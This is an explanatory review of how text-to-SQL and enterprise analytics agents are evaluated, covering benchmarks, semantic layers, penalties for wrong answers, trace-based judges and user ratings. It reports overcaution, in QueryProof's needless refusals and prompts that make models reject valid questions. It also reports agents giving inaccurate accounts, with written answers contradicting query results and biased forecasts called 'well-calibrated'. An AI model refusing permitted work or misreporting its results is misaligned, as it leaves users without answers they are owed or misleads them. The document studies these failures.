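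All scoring follows fixed rules. For answerable tasks, a program compares the output with one or more accepted results. For the others, it checks whether the system responded in the required way. A clarifying question must also contain a word that separates the possible readings. "Do you mean registered or purchasing customers?" would pass, while "What do you mean by customers?" would not. Lee avoided a model judge because its verdicts can change from run to run, and he wanted anyone to be able to reproduce the scores exactly. However, a confusing question also passes if it contains the right word, and nobody tested whether users could act on the questions.

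### What QueryProof does differently

Lee also built QueryProof, a system in which a small model with 7 billion parameters writes the SQL but rules determine how the system responds. It refuses prohibited requests before they reach the model. Next, it abstains if the question concerns a period or concept that the warehouse doesn't cover. It then looks up the question's terms in the semantic layer. "Gross revenue" matches one definition, so QueryProof goes ahead, but "revenue" matches two, so it asks which one the user means.

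When Lee let the model choose between the definitions instead, QueryProof asked slightly fewer needless questions, but it gave four wrong answers to ambiguous requests for every needless question it avoided.

If the system decides to answer, the model writes a query, and the rules check it before and after it runs. The checks cover forbidden joins, missing filters, the wrong period, empty results and impossible values. A further step can pass doubtful cases to a larger model or withhold the answer.

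The main comparison is with a 32-billion-parameter model that received the questions without any of these aids. On 80 test tasks, QueryProof had a Business Truth Rate of 0.537, compared with 0.300 for the larger model, and a False Success Rate of 0.351, compared with 0.754.

| Outcome | QueryProof | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 24 | 16 |
| Correct clarification, abstention or refusal | 19 | 8 |
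| Wrong number for an answerable question | 0 | 4 |
| Answer to an ambiguous question | 4 | 16 |
| Answer to an unanswerable question | 9 | 13 |
| Query that crashed | 0 | 16 |
| Other failure to respond correctly | 24 | 7 |

The False Success Rate counts crashed queries as incorrect answers, although a user would notice a crash. Without the crashed queries, the larger model's rate is 33 out of 49, or 67%. That is still almost twice QueryProof's rate, but the gap is smaller than in the headline figures.

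QueryProof failed most often by being too cautious. It declined 12 questions that it could have answered and asked for needless clarification on 4 more. The step that withholds doubtful answers made this worse, and QueryProof scored slightly higher without that step, at 0.562.

### Answers that passed every check

QueryProof's automatic checks raised no false alarms on 140 queries known to be correct, but they missed many errors. Of the answers that passed every check, 14 of 86 (16%) were wrong during development and 8 of 24 (33%) were wrong on a separate validation set. On the final test, all 37 answers that QueryProof returned had passed the checks, but 13 were wrong, all of them answers to questions it should not have answered.

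Checking a query against definitions can miss cases where the system chose the wrong definition. If the system wrongly interprets "customers" as purchasing customers, the query can apply every filter in that definition and pass, even though the manager meant registered customers. The checks also use the same semantic layer as the rest of the system, so a mistake in a definition would affect both.

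### How much weight the result can bear

Lee alone designed the warehouses, questions, definitions, rules and labels, which could favour QueryProof in ways that are hard to detect. He labelled 50 tasks a second time without seeing his first labels and gave the same label to 46. The four labels that changed were all among the 15 ambiguous tasks, so he found those hard to label consistently.

Content from the test set also reached the system during development. QueryProof's list of synonyms contained five phrases that appeared in none of the development questions but matched all 16 ambiguous test tasks. Lee deleted them before the test and disclosed the problem, but acknowledges that other design decisions may have drawn on knowledge of the test set.

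The 32B model had no access to the semantic layer, so the comparison doesn't show that rules beat a larger model. A more informative baseline used the same small model as QueryProof and could look up definitions in the semantic layer, but had none of the rules. It scored 0.300, which suggests that adding rules to the definitions helped, at least for a small model.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.112 to 0.375 if the 80 tasks are independent. But they come from only 10 templates, and tasks from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. Resampling whole templates gives an interval from −0.125 to 0.562, which includes zero. Ten templates are too few to make this second interval reliable, but the first is clearly too narrow. The ambiguous test tasks come from two templates, and neither involves a term with two written definitions, so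 the test did not check the "revenue" rule.

### Giving models written definitions

A simpler remedy is to put the definitions in the model's prompt. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, tested this with 100 questions about a retail company's data. Each of three models answered every question twice, once with only the schema and once with a short document of definitions added. The researchers dropped one question because its reference query needed too much memory.

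| Model | Schema only, % | With definitions, % | Questions gained | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5 | 67.7 | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5 | 68.7 | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5 | 68.7 | 27 | 4 |

The gains of 17 to 23 points are too large to be due to chance, and they are much larger than the differences between the models. One common error involved a table that records the stock of each product every day. Without the definitions, models often added together the stock from every day, which gave totals about a thousand times too high. The document included an instruction to use the latest day.

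Some of the gain comes from knowing which interpretation of a term the reference uses. In this dataset, "sales" on its own means online sales, a definition missing from the schema. A model that included shop sales would fail, although its interpretation was sensible. Knowing the definition is useful to a company, since its staff want the company's meaning, but this part of the gain isn't evidence that the models wrote better SQL.

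Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under test, also judged the answers. It received the question, the schema, both queries and both sets of rows, but not the document or the name of the system. It gave a strict verdict and a lenient one, which accepted, for example, a percentage in place of a decimal. The published results use the lenient verdict. Rumiantsau and Fokeev argue that any bias towards Claude models would affect both conditions equally. Judge errors that are equally common in both conditions would shrink the measured gain. But if the definitions made the queries look more like the reference, the judge might have accepted more of them for that reason alone, and nobody checked its verdicts by hand.

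Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which sells a semantic layer, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They tested a text document rather than Cube's product, and they published the questions, outputs and verdicts. The analyst who wrote the document had not seen the questions "in their final form", but may have seen drafts. They also mention an unpublished experiment in which a system that used tools to search for equivalent definitions did no better than one given only the schema. How a model gets the definitions may therefore matter as much as whether they exist.

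### Separate error counts in GROUND

An overall accuracy figure doesn't show which definitions a system got wrong. *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) counts several kinds of error separately, using 100 questions about artificial car dealership data. Eighty-two questions call for SQL and 18 call for some form of abstention. All four systems tested use Claude Opus 4.8. The first gets only the schema, the second gets retrieved descriptions of tables and columns, and the third gets the approved business definitions. The fourth, GROUND, also gets the permitted joins and the user's access rights, and it revises any query that fails its automatic checks.

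| System | Correct values, % | Metric errors, % | Join errors, % | Grain errors, % | Filter errors, % | Access errors, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema only | 0 | 1 | 12 | 15 | 78 | 78 |
| Retrieved descriptions | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 | 53 | 53 |
| Definitions | 50 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| GROUND | 95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A metric error means using an unapproved formula, and a grain error can mean counting the lines on repair orders instead of the orders themselves. An access error can mean giving the western region's manager the national total when they ask for service revenue. Ordinary accuracy scores don't catch access errors because the same query may be correct for another user.

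The access check also fails any query that doesn't exclude inactive dealers, and so does the filter check for many questions, which probably explains why the two rates are identical in the first two rows. The system with definitions never received the access rules, so it could hardly have followed them. Pillai concludes that access rules have to be enforced by checks, but no system received the rules without the checks. GROUND had to revise only 9 of its 82 queries, which suggests that it followed the rules mostly because the model had been told them. A company would still want the checks, because a single leak can be serious.

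GROUND's zeros also result partly from the test's design, because the scorer uses the same checks that GROUND must pass before it returns a query. The share of correct values is more independent evidence. In a second test, Pillai used real US vehicle-safety complaints and wrote 40 reference answers by hand. GROUND got all the values right, compared with 62% to 68% for the other systems.

On forty harder questions, GROUND made errors that the checks could not prevent. With Claude Opus 4.8, it invented a metric on 7.5% of them, for example by making up a formula for "year-over-year change", which had no approved definition. With the much weaker Llama 3.3, GROUND made no filter or access errors but got only 25% of the values right. GROUND also used about five times as many tokens as the schema-only system.

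### Whether these tests favour semantic layers

The dealership test supports the objection that a benchmark built around a semantic layer will favour systems that use one. Its correct answers depend on filters that aren't in the schema, such as leaving out warranty work, so the schema-only system got no values right. The same system got 65% right on the real complaints data.

Lee's benchmark has a similar problem with its mix of questions. QueryProof and the 32B model both scored 0.500 on standard questions, so the whole gain came from the other types. If 90% of a company's questions were standard, 5% ambiguous and 5% unanswerable, the published success rates for each type would give QueryProof a score of about 0.48 and the 32B model 0.45, a gain of about 3 points instead of 24.

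Vendors' tests show how much the choice of questions can affect scores. In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, Ganz and Perigaud (2026) compared the semantic layer of their employer, dbt Labs, with ordinary SQL generation. They used 11 insurance questions and ran each 20 times. At first, the layer scored 100% on eight questions and 0% on the other three, which, according to dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark*, needed joins it couldn't express. Ganz and Perigaud then had a language model prepare three extra tables so that the layer could cover all 11 questions.

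| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | SQL generation, % | Semantic layer, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original tables | 64.5 | 72.7 |
| With three extra tables | 90.0 | 98.2 |

The extra tables raised both methods' scores by 25.5 points, so the layer's lead stayed at 8.2 points, which is less than one question out of 11. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the lead grew from 8.2 to 15.9 points.

One advantage of the layer is that many of its failures are visible. When it can't express a question, the user gets an error message instead of a plausible number. But the user can still get a wrong number without warning if the model picks the wrong metric, such as gross revenue when the manager meant net revenue. Ganz and Perigaud therefore go too far when they write that the layer never silently returns wrong data. By their own explanation, the query is guaranteed to be correct only if the model picks the right metric.

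Other vendors have reported high scores without a hand-built layer. In *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark*, Muller-Molina (2026) reports 220 correct answers out of 220 on the same 11 questions, but agrees that the schema alone is not enough. According to *The 7-Table Fallacy* by axiussdc, Jacob Matson of the database company MotherDuck scored 94% to 95% on BIRD's Mini-Dev set using only the schema, and concluded that well-named tables can replace a semantic layer. That score is hard to interpret because Jin and colleagues found faults in more than half of the Mini-Dev examples.

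Together, these tests support the need for business definitions more strongly than they support any particular product. Clear table names, a text document and a formal semantic layer can all supply definitions, but names can't supply every definition a model needs. For example, a model couldn't work out from the column names in the shop's table, however clear, whether Cara counts as a customer who bought something.

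### Scoring the decision to ask

When the definition is missing, a system has to detect this and ask for it. *ABISS* tests this with a simulated user who knows the intended meaning and reveals it only if asked a relevant question. Each ambiguous question has two possible meanings, and the benchmark scores the system once for each, so a system that always guesses can be right at most half the time unless it answers for both meanings at once.

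The table shows ten models' average accuracy on the ambiguous questions. In this part of the test, the prompt included the type of question.

| Condition | BIRD databases, % | Spider databases, % |
|---|---|---|
| Must answer at once | 20.3 | 24.8 |
| May ask the user | 64.6 | 78.9 |
| Gets the meaning in advance | 72.4 | 84.6 |

After a relevant reply, the models did almost as well as when they were given the meaning in advance. Most of the remaining loss came from conversations in which they didn't ask. When they had to classify the questions themselves, they misclassified about half of the ambiguous ones as answerable. They asked for clarification in only 15% of those conversations, compared with 80% when the prompt gave them the right category.

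These figures are probably better than a company would see. The simulated user always has the answer, and that answer never changes, while a manager may not know which definition of revenue the board uses. Language models wrote the questions and reference queries, and two experts who checked a sample considered only 83% of its queries correct.

A system can produce a wrong final query because it clarified the question poorly or because it wrote poor SQL. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) separates the two causes by first giving the system every missing detail and keeping only the questions it then answers correctly. Any later failure on those questions comes mainly from not getting the right information. *ARCS* (2026) also scores clarification and SQL writing separately. Benchmarks also differ in the type of ambiguity they test. According to *Probing Ambiguity* (2026), the ambiguity in AMBROSIA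 comes from the wording of the questions, while in AmbiQT it comes from duplicate columns or tables in the database.

A company could tell its model to look out for flawed questions, but this has a drawback. *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,800 flawed questions and the 1,800 originals they were made from. The flaws include ambiguity, contradictions and missing data.

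| What the prompt tells the model | Flawed questions recognised, % | Original questions that got SQL, % |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about flaws | 31.9 | 98.8 |
| The question may contain errors | 67.2 | 90.3 |
| The question is flawed | 93.1 | 52.3 |

The last prompt is false for the originals, so it mainly tests whether models contradict their instructions. The middle prompt is closer to what a company might use. If 10 of every 100 questions were flawed, a model with that prompt would recognise about 7 of them and withhold SQL for about 9 of the 90 valid ones, so more than half of its objections would be unjustified.

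The middle prompt also helped least with the flaws that matter most here, such as ambiguity. Models recognised 97% of self-contradictory questions but only 24% of ambiguous ones. Some of the apparent false alarms may be justified, because Lin and colleagues treat all the original questions from Spider and BIRD as valid, and some of those questions may themselves be flawed.

### Penalties for confident errors

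*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) points out, for assistants that answer questions from documents, that guessing is always worthwhile if wrong answers carry no penalty. *TrustSQL* removes that incentive by penalizing wrong answers, which can completely reverse a ranking.

The table shows results for two 2024 systems on 952 questions about flights. Half of the questions can't be answered from the database. One system screens out unanswerable questions and then writes SQL. The other also checks its SQL for errors and withholds any that is doubtful.

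| System | Score without a penalty | Score with a penalty of 10 | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screens questions | 88.9 | −2.5 | about 87 |
| Screens questions and checks SQL | 54.5 | 51.4 | 3 |
| Declines every question | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |

The cautious system scores barely better than one that never answers, which scores high because so many of the questions are unanswerable. In *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, only 3% of the hospital questions are unanswerable, so declining them all scores 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o scored 0.08 with a penalty of 1 and −3.02 with a penalty of 9. Adding a monitor that withheld doubtful answers raised the score to 0.24 with a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 9, the monitor withheld so many answers that the system scored 0.03, the same as declining everything.

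Under the same rule, QueryProof's 43 correct responses and 13 wrong answers in Lee's test earn it 43 − 13λ points, where λ is the penalty for each wrong answer. A system that abstained on all 80 tasks would get at least 16 points for the unanswerable ones. QueryProof scores lower than that once the penalty is above about 2. A company that considers a wrong answer three times as bad as a correct response is good would therefore not want to use QueryProof on this mix of questions.

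To decide when to answer, a system needs a reliable estimate of its own accuracy. Some methods use labelled examples to set a confidence threshold, with a guarantee that the error rate will stay below a chosen level. This guarantee depends on the labels. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) set the limit at 10% using ordinary execution accuracy, then scored the answers on a stricter suite of test databases. The error rate was 1.13 to 2.06 times the limit because execution accuracy had labelled some wrong queries as correct.

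Another common way to estimate confidence is to run the model several times and count how often the results agree. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) used this measure to replace most of a complicated confidence score at their company, Numberz.ai. On Spider, the share of correct answers that the system withheld fell from 49.0% to 8.8%. Of the answers it showed without a warning, 95.7% were correct, compared with 92.6% of all answers, according to labels that came mostly from a model.

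Agreement among repeated attempts can't reveal a business definition that all of them missed. Venkat and Anjali give an illustrative case in which someone asks how many sites in one state store a certain chemical. The obvious query filters on the location column and returns 2, but staff stopped filling in that column years ago and now put the state in the site's code. The right answer is 213. A model could run the obvious query five times, get 2 every time and give that answer with high confidence.

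## Studies of analytics systems inside companies

In the Numberz.ai example, someone already knew that the right answer was 213, so it was easy to see that 2 was wrong. When an employee asks a new question, usually nobody has worked out the answer or written a gold query to compare with.

Company use also differs from a benchmark in that the data changes daily, access rules limit which tables each employee may query, and the answer is often a paragraph built on several queries. An answer such as "Revenue rose 5%, mainly because of new customers" combines a number with an explanation, and the explanation can be wrong even if the number is right.

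### Thumbtack's golden answers

Thumbtack, an online marketplace for local services, tested an internal agent that looks up tables, runs queries and writes up what it finds. In *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the agent 50 questions, ten from each of five business areas. They ran each question three times with each of two model configurations, called Fast and Reasoning, which produced 300 traces. A trace is the full record of a run, including the tool calls, queries, outputs, errors and final answer.

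Each question's reference is a "golden answer", which is closer to an analyst's instructions than to a gold query. It can list required and prohibited tables, the date range, filters, calculation steps, an accepted range for the number and claims the answer must not make. The expert responsible for the relevant business area drafted each golden answer, and a second analyst approved it. Drafting and approval took a few hours per question.

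The scorers check each requirement separately, mostly with fixed rules applied to the trace, and return "yes", "partial", "no" or "unknown". "Unknown" means that the scorer couldn't decide, for example because the question has no golden answer. These cases don't count as failures but lower the coverage:

$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{\text{yes} + 0.5 \times \text{partial}}{\text{yes} + \text{partial} + \text{no}}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\text{yes} + \text{partial} + \text{no}}{\text{all runs}}$$

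If 30 runs get 12 "yes", 4 "partial", 4 "no" and 10 "unknown", and each "partial" counts as half a pass, the pass rate excluding unknowns is 14/20, or 70%. Coverage, the share of runs with a known result, is 67%. Counting the unknowns as failures would lower the pass rate to 47%. A pass rate should therefore be reported with its coverage, but the finance scores were published without it.

### What the stronger configuration changed

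| Measure | Fast | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up early | 73% | 0% |
| Answered with real data | 21% | 73% |
| Reached the limit on tool use | 0% | 16% |
| Average time per question | 41 s | 119 s |
| Finance: passed doubtful cases to a person | 29% | 93% |
| Finance: used the required table | 0% | 50% |
| Finance: revenue change in the accepted range | 62% | 83% |
| Finance: gave the required breakdown | 3% | 10% |

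The rise from 21% to 73% means that Reasoning retrieved data from the warehouse far more often, but it doesn't measure how many of the resulting answers were right.

Some of the rise may not come from the model. Fast failed the study's validity check, which is meant to stop set-up faults, such as a failed login, from being counted as the agent's behaviour. The study's rule is to discard or rerun a batch that fails, but Kolli and colleagues still compare the two configurations. Early refusals count towards failing the check, so Fast may have failed because it refused early so often, but a fault in its set-up is also possible.

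Raw error counts can mislead when one system answers more questions than another. The written answer contradicted the query results in 11 runs of the Reasoning system and 8 runs of the Fast system. But Reasoning produced about 110 answers with real data, compared with about 32 for Fast. If all the contradictions were in those answers, the contradiction rates were about 10% for Reasoning and 25% for Fast.

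### Answers that change between runs

Across the three runs, Reasoning changed its tables or its interpretation of the question on 41 of the 50 questions. The values changed on eight more, and only one question got a stable answer. A manager who asked the same question twice could therefore get two different coherent answers, with no sign that the source had changed.

Different tables don't always lead to a different answer, and Kolli and colleagues don't report how many of the 41 questions also got materially different numbers. On the other hand, three runs miss a lot of instability. If an agent picks a second interpretation in one run out of five, the chance that three runs all agree is

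$$0.8^3 + 0.2^3 = 0.52$$

so about half of such questions would look stable. Kolli and colleagues accordingly treat their counts as lower bounds.

Uber had the same problem earlier with QueryGPT, its tool for writing SQL. In *QueryGPT*, Johnson, Busch and Khune (2024) put little weight on changes of about 5% in most measures, because repeating a test on the same system could produce changes that large. An average can also hide changes in individual answers. If ten answers out of 100 go from right to wrong and ten others from wrong to right, the score stays the same. Repeating each question reveals these changes without a golden answer, but it won't detect the error if an agent always uses the same wrong table.

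### A revenue figure within 0.3%

One of Thumbtack's finance questions was how first-quarter revenue compared with the year before. In a typical Reasoning run, the agent chose a plausible revenue table. Its headline figures were within about 0.3% of the golden answer, and its monthly trends were close too. But the golden answer specified a different table. The agent also didn't break revenue down into the number of projects and the revenue per project, or check what had driven the change, both of which the golden answer required.

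The breakdown can show changes that aren't visible in the total. For example, if revenue rose 5%, the number of projects might have fallen 5% while revenue per project rose about 10.5%.

There is a good case for accepting the answer. The question called for a comparison, and a manager who wants to know whether revenue rose gets the right information. Few managers would call an analyst wrong for giving the same figure. The golden answer requires a table and breakdown that the question doesn't mention, and the agent had no semantic layer identifying the official table.

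The case against it is that the match may not last. Two revenue tables can agree in one quarter and diverge in the next, for instance if only one deducts late refunds. Small errors also grow when the result is a rate of change. If revenue rose 5%, but this year's figure is 0.3% too high and last year's is 0.3% too low, the agent will report 5.6%. A finance department also needs its reports to agree with each other, which they won't if each draws on a different table.

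The figure seems accurate enough for an informal question, but the answer is incomplete as a finance report, and Kolli and colleagues describe it the same way. A single pass or fail grade can't show both judgments, so it makes sense to score the number, the source and the method separately.

The same faults were common in Reasoning's 30 finance runs. Fifteen used an unofficial source, and 27 lacked the required breakdown. Kolli and colleagues argue that a grader who read only the final answers would have found every answer complete and plausible. But a grader who also had the correct figures would have caught some errors, since Reasoning scored only 83% on whether its revenue comparisons fell in the accepted range.

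These rates are based on very few questions. Only the 10 finance questions had complete golden answers, and three runs of one question are not three independent tests. Nobody measured how often two experts, working separately, would require the same source and steps. This matters most for the breakdown, where a 10% pass rate could mean that the agent analyses revenue poorly or that the golden answers require an in-house method nobody had given it.

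### Judging the trace or only the answer

A scorer can check sources and steps only if it has a record of them, called a trace. Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks*, measured how much the trace helps. They recorded runs by two Amazon agents that analyse supply-chain forecasts. Experts labelled 72 of the runs and found at least one fault in 33. Three software packages then scored the same recordings. The kappas below are calculated from the published counts.

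| Scoring method | Faulty runs accepted (of 33) | Sound runs rejected (of 39) | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge with the full trace | 3 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Model judge with text only | 4 | 19 | 0.38 |
| Fixed text comparisons | 0 | 39 | 0 |

The text-only judge received descriptions of the agents' tool results but not the data in them, so it often couldn't confirm the numbers in an answer. It caught one of nine tool-use faults, while the judge with the trace caught eight. Both judges received the SQL, and both caught 25 of 28 SQL faults. The judges' prompts also differed, so the trace may not explain the whole gap, but the judges differed most on the faults that only a trace would reveal.

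The automated flags also led the reviewers to change nine of their own labels from pass to fail. In four of these runs, an agent had called forecasts "well-calibrated" when they were consistently too low, and the reviewer, who didn't know the measure well, had accepted this. The other five resemble Thumbtack's revenue case, because the queries returned correct results but broke a company rule about which filters to use. Changing labels after a judge flags them makes the judge look better, but leaving out the nine runs lowered the detection rates by only a few points.

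One agent reported that there was no data because of a fault in its SQL. It had used a text function in a way that its database doesn't support, and the database returned an empty string instead of an error, so the query matched no rows. Reviewers who spot-checked the agent's work had missed the fault because the SQL looked valid.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how consistent the judges were by having them assess the same recordings five times. The judge with the trace gave the same verdict every time in 82% of cases on average, and the text-only judge did so in 92%. They conclude that this is too unreliable for approving or blocking a software release automatically. The 82% average includes some weak combinations of model and task. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the verdicts on whether an answer was faithful to the data and met the user's goal never changed.

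### Scoring without a reference or a database

Golden answers and detailed scoring rules cover only questions prepared in advance. Arif and Singh designed their reference-free judge for the rest. It gives a score out of 100 without running the query. The filters and the overall verdict can each earn up to 5 points, and the confidence multiplier is 1, 0.8 or 0.5.

This arithmetic can give a query a higher score when the judge is more confident that the query is wrong. Query B from the shop example has the right filters but counts orders instead of customers. If the judge labels it "incorrect" with high confidence, the query gets 5 points for its filters and none for the verdict, which makes 50 out of 100. That is just enough for the "marginal" tier instead of "poor". With low confidence, the score drops to 25.

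There is little evidence that the scores are accurate. Arif and Singh report averages of 87.4, 82.1 and 91.3 for three agents in production, but these are the judge's own scores, so they can't show whether the judge is right. They say they chose the confidence thresholds using developers' labels on a sample of production queries, but they don't give the sample size or the rate of agreement. Without a proper check, errors like those of the telecom company's judge could go unnoticed.

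Without the schema, the judge can't detect an invented table or column. It also doesn't compare joins, so a join that counts each order twice could easily pass. Arif and Singh acknowledge that the judge is also less accurate on deeply nested queries and window functions.

Other errors depend on the data. One of the study's example queries finds spending in China by matching any country name that contains "China", and the study treats this filter as correct. In a table that uses the World Bank's country names, the total would also include spending in "Hong Kong SAR, China". The judge has no way to check which names the table uses.

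*TraceSQL* (2026) tests two other reference-free judges on BIRD's 1,534 gold queries, and they accepted only 60% and 63%. The audits put the share of wrong gold queries at roughly 20% to 40%, so even a perfect judge would reject many of them, and these rates alone don't show that the judges reject too many correct queries. The judges' errors are clearer in the results for single databases. On the questions about debit cards, one judge accepted 69% of the gold queries and the other 30%, so they gave opposite verdicts on at least 39% of the queries, and one of the two was wrong each time.

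### Test questions for changing data

Several companies also prepare reference answers for important questions and have to keep them up to date. In *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent*, Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026) pair each test question with a gold query. A model grader compares the agent's SQL and results with those of the gold query, allowing extra columns that don't affect the answer. Rerunning the gold query keeps the expected answer current, although the query can go out of date when a definition changes. The tests run continuously during development, but Xu, Suresh and Tang give no accuracy figure.

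Anthropic (2026) ties its test questions to the data as of a fixed date, or grades the agent's query instead of the number it returns. The agent relies on written notes about tables and definitions. Within a month of launch, its accuracy on the tests fell from about 95% to about 65% because the data had changed and no longer matched the notes. Anthropic's staff now update the notes together with the data models, and the company reports that accuracy is back to about 95%. That figure comes from the prepared questions, and Anthropic says such tests don't show how well an agent performs in live use.

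*The Agentic Analytics Benchmark* (Brown, 2026) tests models on questions that employees of the database company ClickHouse had asked at work. The company rebuilt its warehouse with artificial data so that every model would query the same tables. The questions had no verified answers, so three models from different companies answered each one. If at least two agreed, their answer became the reference. ClickHouse dropped the 39 questions, out of 243, on which all three differed. After a legal review, 201 questions remained, and the best of 28 models, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 76.6% of them correctly.

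Brown acknowledges that two models can make the same mistake and that nobody knows how often this happened. Dropping the disputed questions probably removed some of the most ambiguous ones, which companies have good reason to test. The types of failure are still informative. In every model that failed often enough to measure, a wrong plan caused 53% to 82% of failures, and hardly any failures were crashes.

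Expert labels on real company queries are harder to get, partly because of access rules. At the data and marketing company Merkle, every client query needed approval before it could go to annotators, which limited the sample to 150. *BADGER* (Serrao, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) used a model to match the columns of two outputs and fixed rules to compare the values. The resulting score agreed with three experts at a kappa of 0.72, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.75 on a version of kappa for several raters. That is about as well as a score can be expected to do, but the score still needs a gold query prepared in advance.

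Access rules can also change an agent's answers. OpenAI's agent uses the permissions of whoever is asking and may use other data if that person can't open a table, so two employees could get different numbers for the same question. A test under a developer's account wouldn't reveal this. Anthropic's agent in Slack, a workplace chat service, uses one shared account instead. According to *Self-service data analytics in Slack* (Peng and Zhao, 2026), this gives everyone in a channel the agent's access, so the company limits the account to approved tables and hides personal data from it.

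### Expert ratings and user ratings

Both expert and user ratings are public for LinkedIn's SQL Bot, an earlier system. For *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics*, Chen, Bundele and colleagues (2025) collected 133 questions and reference queries from experts in 10 product areas. Of these questions, 60% had more than one valid answer, often because several tables held the same information. LinkedIn (2024) had already warned about this in a conference talk and recommended using model judges alongside human reviewers.

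Experts rated 124 of the bot's answers from 1 to 5 and gave 53% a 4 or 5, which the paper describes as "correct or close to correct". But an answer with a wrong date filter can still get a 4 under the scoring guide. For the shop, that could mean reporting October's customers instead of November's. The share of answers with the right number was therefore probably below 53%. Incorrect filters were the most common fault, at 24%, while 4% of the answers had an incorrect join.

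Users rated the bot's queries more generously than the expert reviewers did. In a survey, 95% rated them at least passable with some changes, and 39% rated them "very good" or "excellent". The survey and the expert review covered different questions, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Users pasted the bot's code from a third of chat sessions into the SQL editor, which shows only that they found it worth using, perhaps as a draft to correct.

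Other user measures have similar limits. At Uber, about 78% of QueryGPT's users said it saved them time compared with writing a query from scratch, but users also save time when they accept a wrong query without checking it. In *RAG-Driven Data Quality Governance for Enterprise ERP Systems* (2025), 47 employees asked 2,847 questions over six months and rated the system 4.3 out of 5 on average, even though about 16% of its queries failed to run.

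### Why user acceptance is weak evidence

Anthropic's data team uses thumbs-down reactions and corrections in Slack to estimate accuracy between tests. Peng and Zhao also explain that users miss errors because a Slack answer may contain only one or two numbers, without the trend lines and related figures that a dashboard would show. Users who don't know the data well will probably accept a wrong number.

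A short calculation shows how much this affects the measure. Let a be the share of answers that are right and d the share of wrong answers that users object to. If they never object to a right answer, the complaint rate is

$$c = (1-a)\,d$$

Suppose 80% of answers are right. If the users are analysts who spot half of the errors, 10% of answers will draw a complaint. If they are managers who spot one error in twenty, only 1% will. The complaint rate could therefore fall by nine tenths when a company extends the tool from analysts to managers, with no change in accuracy. If accuracy then dropped from 80% to 60%, the managers' complaints would rise only from 1% to 2% of answers, which is easy to mistake for random variation.

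Even people who can read SQL miss errors in AI-generated queries, and managers who can't read it are less able to check them. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), 20 people who knew SQL worked on questions from BIRD. Those who wrote the queries by hand got 64% right. Those who used an assistant built on GPT-4o got 46% right, even though they spent their time checking whether its SQL matched what they wanted. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, and some of BIRD's reference answers are wrong.

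Anthropic turns users' corrections into new test questions, which helps prevent the same error from recurring, but this method misses errors that nobody notices. The company partly addresses this by showing the source and age of the data under each answer, requiring a person to approve anything meant for senior leaders, and comparing key figures with an official dashboard every day. It acknowledges that it has no robust solution for plausible wrong answers that nobody questions.

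Analysts could look for such errors by checking a random sample of the answers that drew no complaint. In the example with managers, 100 answers would include 20 wrong ones and produce one complaint. Of the 99 answers that nobody questioned, 19 would be wrong, so checking 50 of them at random would turn up about 10 wrong answers.
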